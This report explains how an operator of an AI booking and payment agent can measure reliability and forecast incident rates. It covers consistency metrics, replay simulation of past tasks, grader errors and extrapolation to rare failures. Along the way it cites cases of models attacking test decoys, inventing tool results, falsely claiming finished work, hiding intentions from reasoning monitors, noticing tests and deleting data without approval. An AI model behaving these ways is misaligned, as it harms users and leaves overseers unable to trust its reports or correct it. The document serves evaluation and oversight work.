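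Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the final results for 15 agents. Accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and the least accurate agent scored 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. The most accurate agent (0.77) and the least accurate (0.72) had similar overall consistency scores. Most of the gap in reliability between them came from predictability, where the most accurate agent scored 0.81 and the least accurate 0.43.

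Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This is partly because the robustness scores were already between 0.84 and 0.99 and had little room to rise. Consistency had more room, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

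Accuracy and outcome consistency together show how much of the apparent randomness comes from repetition. Results vary partly because some tasks are harder than others, and partly because the same task comes out differently each time. With accuracy A, outcome consistency C and five runs per task, the share due to repetition is roughly

1.25 × (1 − C) / [4A(1 − A)].

Princeton University's *Agent* page gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 62.8 percent on GAIA, and its *Benchmark* page gives an outcome consistency of 0.60. A little over half of the variation in results therefore came from differences between repeated runs of the same task. On τ-bench, the same model had an accuracy of 79.5 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, so only about a third of the variation came from repeated runs. Knowing the task would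 have removed most of the uncertainty about the results on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but less than half of it on GAIA's open-ended tasks.

Agents were also better at choosing the same types of action in each run than at doing them in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes charges a credit card before it checks the stock and sometimes afterwards. Both runs may succeed, but if they are interrupted halfway, the one that charges first can leave a customer who has paid for a product that is out of stock. The operator can remove this variation by locking the payment tool until the agent has checked the stock.

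Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that is always right, but point out that current agents are far from it. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that reliability would stop mattering for autonomous high-stakes work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 percent. The operator's agent avoids incidents on 99.98 percent of its tasks, which is inside that range, but it still causes 200 incidents a month. Whether unpredictable failures matter also depends on the number of tasks and the harm from each failure.

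### Consistent errors and variable errors

An agent that keeps booking appointments for the wrong day might always choose the day after the right one, or might choose the day before as often as the day after. It is one day out every time in both cases, but the errors have different structures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate them with a standard formula from statistics:

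error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. The agent that is always a day late has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0, while the other has a bias of 0 and a variance of 1. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

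They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes that matter for safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one disconnection question, picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time. They took at least 30 samples per question, which they found was enough for stable averages over a whole set of questions but not necessarily for a single question. The operator's replay test has the same limit, because 30 runs of one task will miss a 1-in-100 failure about three times out of four.

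Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning and the number of actions in every setting the researchers studied. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split each question's answers at the median amount of reasoning. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that length causes the variation, since a model may also reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. The operator therefore shouldn't expect a cap on reasoning to help, but it can treat unusual length as a warning and send a booking to a person if the agent has taken 40 steps on one that normally takes ten.

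Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small purpose-built models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues also report that eleven raters judged more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models to be less coherent, but the impressions of so few people are weak evidence.

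When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

They predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One objection is that variable errors on a benchmark don't show that a system has no goal. A chess beginner wants to win but loses in a different way each time. The measure is also a poor guide to rare misbehaviour. On a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence on a single task equals the pass rate, so an agent that deliberately diverted one payment in 5,000 would have an error-incoherence of 0.9998, almost the highest possible.

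Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They chose tasks with clear right answers because bias exists only relative to a known target, and they say that finding hidden goals remains important. They also worry that where developers have specified the training objective badly, consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve. These points answer the objection to their measurements but not to their prediction about advanced systems, which goes further than tests with known answers can support. The operator can apply the findings to ordinary mistakes on long tasks, but shouldn't use them to rule out deliberate misuse of its payment system.

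### Changing one condition at a time

Once the operator knows which tasks fail on some runs, it can try to find out why by changing one thing, such as the wording of the request or the format of a date, and repeating the 30 runs of each task. This takes far fewer runs than testing ordinary tasks, where 5,000 runs with each of two date formats would produce about one incident each, too few to compare. If the 200 failed tasks have an average failure risk of 20 percent, 6,000 runs will produce about 1,200 failures. If an unambiguous date format cuts that to 600, the original format is clearly a cause.

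In their tests, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail on purpose, changed the format of data and tools, and rephrased the instructions without changing the meaning. Most agents coped well with failing tools and new formats, but some had more trouble with rephrasing. The tracker's score for rephrasing is the accuracy with rephrased instructions divided by the accuracy with the original ones, up to a maximum of 1. Scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. On GAIA alone, the lowest score was 0.66, which means that agent's accuracy fell by about a third with rephrased instructions.

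A ratio like this can hide changes that cancel out. If rephrasing makes the agent fail five tasks it had passed and pass five it had failed, the ratio is still 1. An operator that wants to know where failures will occur should compare the results task by task.

Rephrasing generally did less damage on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service task allows only a few sequences of actions, while on an open-ended task a slight misreading can start a completely different search. The operator can therefore give the agent a fixed set of steps for common tasks such as changing an appointment.

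If one condition explains many failures, the operator can fix it or send tasks with that condition to a person. If the results vary with every small change and nobody can find a pattern, the operator may as well treat those failures as random, at least until somebody has a better idea of what to test.

### Comparing the sites

Even if all 200 sites are identical and incidents fall on them by chance alone, a few will look bad in any month. To check whether some really are worse, the operator divides the variance of the month's 200 incident counts by their mean. If the counts come from chance alone, this ratio should be near 1, and with 200 sites it will lie between about 0.8 and 1.2 in 19 months out of 20. With a mean of 1, a variance of 4 would put the ratio far outside that range and would mean that incidents cluster at certain sites.

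Suppose that the clustering comes from lasting differences between the sites, such as old software or unusual customers. The best simple forecast for a site then combines the overall average with the site's own count x. If D is the ratio of variance to mean, and the overall average is 1, the site should expect

1/D + (1 − 1/D)x

incidents next month. When D is 1, this gives 1 for every site, whatever happened last month. When D is 4, it gives 0.25 + 0.75x. The table assumes that the sites' underlying rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for such data.

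| Incidents at a site last month | Sites, if D = 1 | Expected next month at each | Sites, if D = 4 | Expected next month at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 1 | 126 | 0.25 |
| One | 74 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| Two | 37 | 1 | 16 | 1.75 |
| Three or more | 16 | 1 | 27 | about 4 |

The operator might send an engineer to last month's ten worst sites. If incidents fall by chance, those sites had about 35 incidents last month and will have about ten next month, the same as any other ten sites. The visits would have no effect but would appear to have prevented 25 incidents. If the variance is 4 and the differences last, the ten worst sites had about 77 incidents and will have about 60 next month without a visit, so an engineer who goes to 5 percent of the sites can work on 30 percent of the incidents.

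A variance of 4 can also arise without lasting differences between sites. If incidents always arrive four at a time, as when one corrupted file spoils four bookings, and each site has such a burst about once every four months, the mean is still 1 and the variance is still 4. The next burst can come at any site, so visiting last month's worst sites is again useless. The operator can tell the two situations apart by comparing two months, because the same sites will have high counts in both only if the differences last.

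Small differences between sites take longer to find. If the sites' true monthly rates typically differ from the average by 0.3, the ratio is about 1.09 for a single month, which could easily be chance, but about 2.1 for a year's totals, which is unlikely to be chance. The operator also has to allow for how busy each site is, since a site with twice as many tasks would normally have twice as many incidents without being any worse.

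### Looking for a common cause

Comparing sites can miss a problem that affects all of them equally. If a faulty update doubles the incident rate everywhere, the average per site and the variance both rise to 2, so their ratio stays at 1. The total reveals the problem, because 400 incidents is far more than chance would produce when the expected total is 200.

Daily totals give an earlier warning. The operator normally sees six or seven incidents a day, and chance alone would produce a day with 16 or more only about once in two years. After such a day, the operator should look for a feature that many of the incidents share, such as a model version, a tool, a supplier or a type of document, and check how often it appears across all tasks. If 60 percent of the incidents involve the booking tool but only 20 percent of all tasks do, a task with that tool has six times the risk of a task without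 it. If the operator compares enough features, one will stand out by chance, so the next step is to replay the tasks with that feature changed.

If the operator finds a common cause, it can repair 200 sites with one correction, or stop the agent everywhere while an engineer looks for that correction. The operator also needs enough people on call for a day when most sites have trouble at once, even if the monthly average is low.

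The model itself can be a common cause, since all 200 sites use it. Checking important tasks with a model from another supplier may not avoid this problem. Toloka, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, says in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that many agent failures recur on a retry and that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way. The company has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but an operator can check the claim on its own tasks. If each of two models fails 10 percent of a set of difficult tasks and the failures are independent, both will fail on about 1 percent. If both fail on 8 percent, they are mostly making the same mistakes, and the second model will catch only one in five of the first one's failures.

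## Estimating how often failures will occur

The operator has counted the incidents its present agent causes, about 200 a month. It has no such count for a version it hasn't installed, or for kinds of incident too rare to have happened yet. It has to estimate those rates from tests, and a test without any failures is much weaker evidence of a low rate than the operator might expect.

### What a clean test shows

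Suppose the operator tries a new version on 3,000 tasks and nothing goes wrong. If each task has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5 percent. The operator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At a million tasks a month, there could still be 1,000 incidents a month, five times as many as now.

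In general, n clean tests give an upper limit of about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Incidents a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

The last row needs as many tests as the agent does tasks in two and a half years.

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, so the limit isn't a forecast. A test of 3,000 tasks also doesn't reliably distinguish good versions from bad ones. A version with the present rate of 1 failure in 5,000 tasks would pass without a failure 55 percent of the time, and a version twice as bad would pass 30 percent of the time. To estimate the rate, the operator needs to see failures. An estimate based on 100 failures has a margin of error of about 20 percent, and at a rate of 1 in 5,000, seeing that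 many takes about 500,000 tests.

These estimates assume that the tests are a fair sample of the real work. If the operator runs 100 tasks 30 times each, and each task either always fails or never does, the 3,000 runs give no more information than 100 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the person who checks the results overlooks half of the failures, the limit doubles.

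Finding no failures on one kind of task is also weak evidence about how often a model will fail on other kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking decoys in the surrounding test system. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real use, because the test covers only two decoy services and one unusual kind of task.

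### Replaying past work with a new model

The operator already has a fair sample of real tasks in its own records. Deployment simulation uses such records to forecast how an unreleased model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
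2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model apply it to every reply. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The operator could do much the same with last month's bookings and payments before it accepts an update from the supplier.

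Williams and colleagues tested the method on four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using the versions that reason before answering. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

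The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84 percent of cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The fairest comparison is with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of past conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, which covers only some of the disallowed content. On the 13 large changes that both methods covered, the simulation was right 12 times (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts seven times (54 percent). When small changes are included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

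Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The test recorded no such failures for any model, so it couldn't show an increase or a decrease. Any test that records no failures has the same weakness when the operator uses it to compare two versions.

### Whether it beats last time's rate

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the method can tell common misbehaviour from rare, which a forecaster who knew only last year's rates could do too. For example, models claim to have finished work that they haven't finished about 70 times as often as they produce unsafe material on self-harm. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

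Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple forecast, but overall it didn't. It scored better on 11 of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate was steadier. They explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that their simulation had a fixed bias, which matters most when little has changed.

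The simulation's forecasts varied in accuracy. GPT-5.2 misstated or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207, so anyone who relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, the simulation forecast 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The operator would have prepared for 17 incidents a month and had 352. The old rate of 11 per 100,000 was also too low, but by a factor of three instead of 21.

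OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, though the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

The timing of the forecasts also affects how much they prove. Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The revised forecasts are a fair test of the method, although OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected mistakes in the figures for both comparison methods. The simulation still gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts on six of nine kinds of content, but the team doesn't treat this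 result as confirmed because of the late corrections.

### Where the errors come from

A simulation can go wrong because the test system differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed two sets of messages to GPT-5.4, one from old conversations with GPT-5.2 and one from real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Differences between GPT-5.4's replayed and original answers to its own users must come from the test system or from chance. If its replayed answers differ between the two sets, that difference comes from the change in what users sent.

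The two errors multiply, so they can cancel and leave the forecast right by luck, as when the test system halves the apparent rate and the old messages double it. Most of the largest errors came from the test system. With a perfect test system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software that served real users. They have since changed it.

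OpenAI now reduces this problem by comparing simulations of the new model and the old one, so that any bias common to both should cancel out (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The operator also knows the old version's real failure rate and can use it to correct the forecast for the new one. Suppose the old version causes 200 real incidents a month but only 100 in simulation. If the new version causes 150 in simulation, the best forecast is 300, because the simulation seems to miss half of the incidents. This works only if the simulation misses the same share for both versions.

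The GPT-5.6 card also reports how well a simulation of GPT-5.5 reproduced the real rates in GPT-5.5's conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure the quality of the test system and exclude error from changes in traffic. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but says it can't check them fairly because it has since changed the simulation. An operator that improves its simulation should therefore keep the old one until it has checked the old forecasts. Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI's own releases, since outsiders don't have its conversations.

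Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. For the kinds that varied most, the change between models was larger. Some of the variation may come from updates to the model's standing instructions. If the operator compares the old version in March with the new one in April, it may therefore mistake a change in its customers for an effect of the new version. Replaying the same tasks with both versions avoids this.

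Williams and colleagues used past conversations from a long period, but later thought the most recent ones might have worked better. Choosing a period is harder for a seasonal business. An operator that forecasts January's failures from December's tasks will have hardly any product returns in its sample, though returns are common in January. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and of use.

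### Mistakes by the grader

The forecast counts the tasks that the grader flags, which aren't always the ones that went wrong. Suppose the grader catches all of the operator's 200 incidents in a million tasks but also flags one good task in 1,000. It will report about 1,200 incidents, six times the real number. Using the same grader to check the forecast after release won't reveal the mistake, because both numbers will be too high. The operator can correct it by having a person read 100 of the flagged tasks. If 17 are real incidents, about 17 percent of the flags are right. To find incidents the grader missed, the person also has to read unflagged tasks, which takes much longer because real incidents are so rare among them.

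OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, so they would miss a model that left its intentions out of that reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-6 Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop may be due to misbehaviour the graders missed.

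Only the search in the third step can find new kinds of misbehaviour, because they have no grader yet. In a retrospective test, that search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and a fairly common one. After GPT-5.4's release, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would have found any new kind with a rate above about 1 in 35,000, assuming that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. At the operator's scale, such a search could miss a new kind of incident that happens up to 29 times a month.

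### Whether the model notices the test

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may then behave better, which would make the estimated failure rate too low. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled about 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests.

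In conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in between 1.2 and 26.8 percent of samples, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 62 to 76 percent of those tests and in 0.12 percent of real conversations. On every measure, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. This gives the operator a good reason to test with last month's real requests instead of invented ones. However, the measures can't detect a model that notices a test without saying so.

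### Agents that use tools

An agent changes things as it works, so replaying its tasks is harder than replaying a chat. If the operator lets the new version work on live calendars and accounts, the test can cause the incidents it was meant to forecast. If the operator replaces these with crude imitations, the agent may behave differently.

Williams and colleagues tried a more careful simulation with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tools' responses, using the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent when it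 had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports a rate of 42 percent with a newer model as the judge.

Failure rates are a better test of a simulation than realism, because two runs can look equally real and still differ in how often they go wrong. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. Another simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously overreach more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting data without approval, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use inside the company. Some of the replayed tasks came from early use of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which makes this second match weaker evidence.

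An operator with fewer resources can simulate only part of the system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a way to screen customer-service agents that simulates any tool that can change something and can leave read-only tools live. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes, and the screen caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. At that speed, 500,000 tasks would take about five weeks unless the operator ran many batches at once. The screen doesn't test the effects of the agent's actions or any records that persist afterwards, so it would miss a wrong record that leads to more mistakes later.

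Past records are also a poor guide when the agent starts a new kind of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Replaying thousands of five-minute tasks would probably not have shown how an agent behaves in the tenth hour of a long task.

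### Forecasting with public conversations

Outside auditors usually don't have a developer's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

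For kinds of misbehaviour that graders detect partly from the model's reasoning, the average error was 2.5 with access to that reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Old public conversations are therefore good enough to roughly compare two suppliers' models, at least for chat. An operator with its own records has better data than these auditors, even if it knows much less about the model.

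### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the operator would have five incidents a month, which is too many if any one of them could close the business.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from queries that haven't failed yet. Running the same query many times, as in the replay of failed tasks, gives an estimate of its elicitation probability, the probability p that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. Two tasks may both have passed even though one has a 1 in a million risk of failing and the other has a 1 in 100 risk, which is high enough to be a warning.

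The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each of, for example, 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out what share of the queries score at least that high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the highest and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares against the scores.
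4. Extend the line to a share such as 1 in a million, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a line that is approximately straight at the high end. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this type. They support the assumption with a plausible analogy to the way language models improve in training, but they don't prove it.

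A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1 in 100 of the operator's tasks has a 0.001 probability of sending a payment to the wrong account, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a 0.01 probability. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives the rest of the table.

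| Rank of the task | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | about 0.05 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | about 0.13 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | about 0.26 |

Jones and colleagues calculate three measures of risk from such a line:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. For a month of a million tasks, it is about 0.26.
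- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.13, it is 1 in 100,000, or ten tasks a month.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one failure when every query runs once. The formula is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In this example the aggregate risk is almost 1. The riskiest 10,000 tasks would produce about 50 wrong payments a month, and more than 40 of these would come from tasks that each have a risk below 5 percent. The operator therefore couldn't solve the problem by finding the few worst tasks. If the same line also describes the safer tasks, a test that ran 1,000 tasks once each would find no wrong payments more than nine times in ten.

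### How accurate the rare-failure forecasts are

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely four of Anthropic's Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses the curve to calculate the extremes.

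The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is poor for planning. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

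When Jones and colleagues used more requests to forecast how often a behaviour would occur, their own method improved slightly, while the baseline got worse. The baseline probably got worse because most of the extra requests were ordinary. They make its bell curve fit the middle of the data more closely, but the dangerous requests are at the edge.

The errors were large partly because the probability of one exact answer is usually tiny. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained the key information, which is closer to what an operator cares about. They ran each request at least 100 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast the worst among up to 10,000 requests. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no later request would be worse than the worst one in the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three.

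The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere. The method's average error in forecasting the worst case was 0.06, against 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour.

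### What the straight line can miss

Ten points are not many to extrapolate from. In the operator's example, if the measured probability for the top 1 in 1,000 had been 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for the top 1 in a million would be 0.49 instead of 0.26. With a measurement of 0.005, it would be 0.09. In the experiments, the researchers never forecast more than 1,000 times beyond their test set, because they needed real data to check the result. They expect the line to continue further, but haven't shown that it does.

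A more serious problem is that the worst tasks may not follow the same trend. Suppose one task in 50,000 contains a message written to trick the agent, and the agent falls for it every time. A test set of 1,000 tasks has only a 2 percent chance of including such a task, and the scores on ordinary tasks don't reveal the problem. The trend line would miss 20 incidents a month. A simulation with 500,000 past tasks would include about ten such messages if someone had already been sending them. Jones and colleagues assume that the tested queries and the later ones come from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

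Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model in a single pass. An operator can't do that for a long task with many possible wrong endings, so it has to run the task repeatedly. If a task fails with a probability of 0.001, seeing about ten failures takes 10,000 runs, and testing 1,000 tasks that way takes ten million. Only the ten riskiest tasks affect the estimate, so Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on tasks that look safe.

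They also suggest importance sampling, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops further. Testers alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in a million runs and the altered copy gives it once in 100. In 10,000 runs, the copy produces about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer, because the real model is 10,000 times less likely to give it. The total is therefore 0.01 harmful answers in 10,000 runs, or one in a million. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an operator that rents its agent from a supplier usually doesn't have.

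Williams and colleagues propose a related way to find rarer failures in simulation, by replaying a larger share of the risky tasks and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose the operator has the assessor from the earlier example, whose 20,000 flagged tasks a month contain half of the incidents. The operator could replay all of the flagged tasks and 20,000 of the 980,000 others. With only 40,000 runs, it would find about 100 incidents among the flagged tasks, enough for a good estimate. It would find only about two among the others, so it would still know little about failures in tasks the assessor doesn't flag.

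### Choosing a method

| | Clean test | Deployment simulation | Line through the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Test tasks and somebody to check them | Recent records, realistic tools and a grader | Many runs of each task, or access to the model's probabilities |
| What it assumes | The tests resemble real work | Future work resembles the records, and the test system behaves like the real one | The riskiest future tasks follow the same trend as the riskiest tested ones |
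| Cost for the operator | 3,000 runs for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 runs to see about 100 incidents | Up to ten million runs for 1,000 tasks |
| What it misses | Anything rarer than the limit | Failures too rare for the sample, and effects that build up over time | Rare causes that are absent from the tested tasks |

The operator can estimate the rate of ordinary incidents by starting from the present 200 a month and using a simulation to look for large changes. It makes sense to change this estimate only if the new version does clearly better or worse than the old one on the same tasks. Extrapolation is worth the effort for one or two severe kinds of failure, such as large payments to the wrong account. Even there, tenfold errors are common enough that the operator should use the result mainly to decide where to put limits and checks.

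A method's past errors also show how wide a range to plan for around its forecast. If a simulation predicts 200 incidents a month, an error of a factor of 1.5 would mean a real number between about 130 and 300. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would mean more than 4,000. The operator can afford enough staff to handle 300 incidents, but it will have to stop the agent if there are 4,000.

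## Checking whether an estimate holds in new conditions

The operator's figure of 200 incidents a month describes one agent with certain tools and certain customers. It can become a poor forecast when the inputs change, when the agent gains new tools or permissions, when people or the agent react to being watched, or when agents start to affect one another. Each of these changes needs a separate check.

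### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is easiest to handle when the agent gets the same types of task in different proportions. Suppose in December the agent handles 50,000 product returns, which cause 50 incidents, and 950,000 other tasks, which cause 150. In January it again handles a million tasks, but 250,000 of them are returns. If the incident rate for each group stays the same, returns will cause 250 incidents and the other tasks about 118, for a total of about 368.

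The operator can then check the estimate against January's actual total. If the total is close to 368, only the mix of tasks has changed. If it is 600, the agent is also failing more often on the same kinds of task, and the operator has to find out why.

This correction doesn't work for tasks unlike any in the records, because there is no earlier failure rate for them. The operator can at least count these tasks by sorting each month's tasks into known types and keeping a category for those that fit none. If that category grows from 1 to 5 percent of all tasks, the operator has no estimate for one task in 20.

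Changed inputs may distort an estimate less than people expect, at least within one product. In the ChatGPT forecasts by Williams and colleagues, changed inputs mattered less than flaws in the test system. But all the messages came from users of the same service within eight months. An operator that moves its agent from hairdressers to clinics makes a much bigger change.

### When the agent gains new tools or permissions

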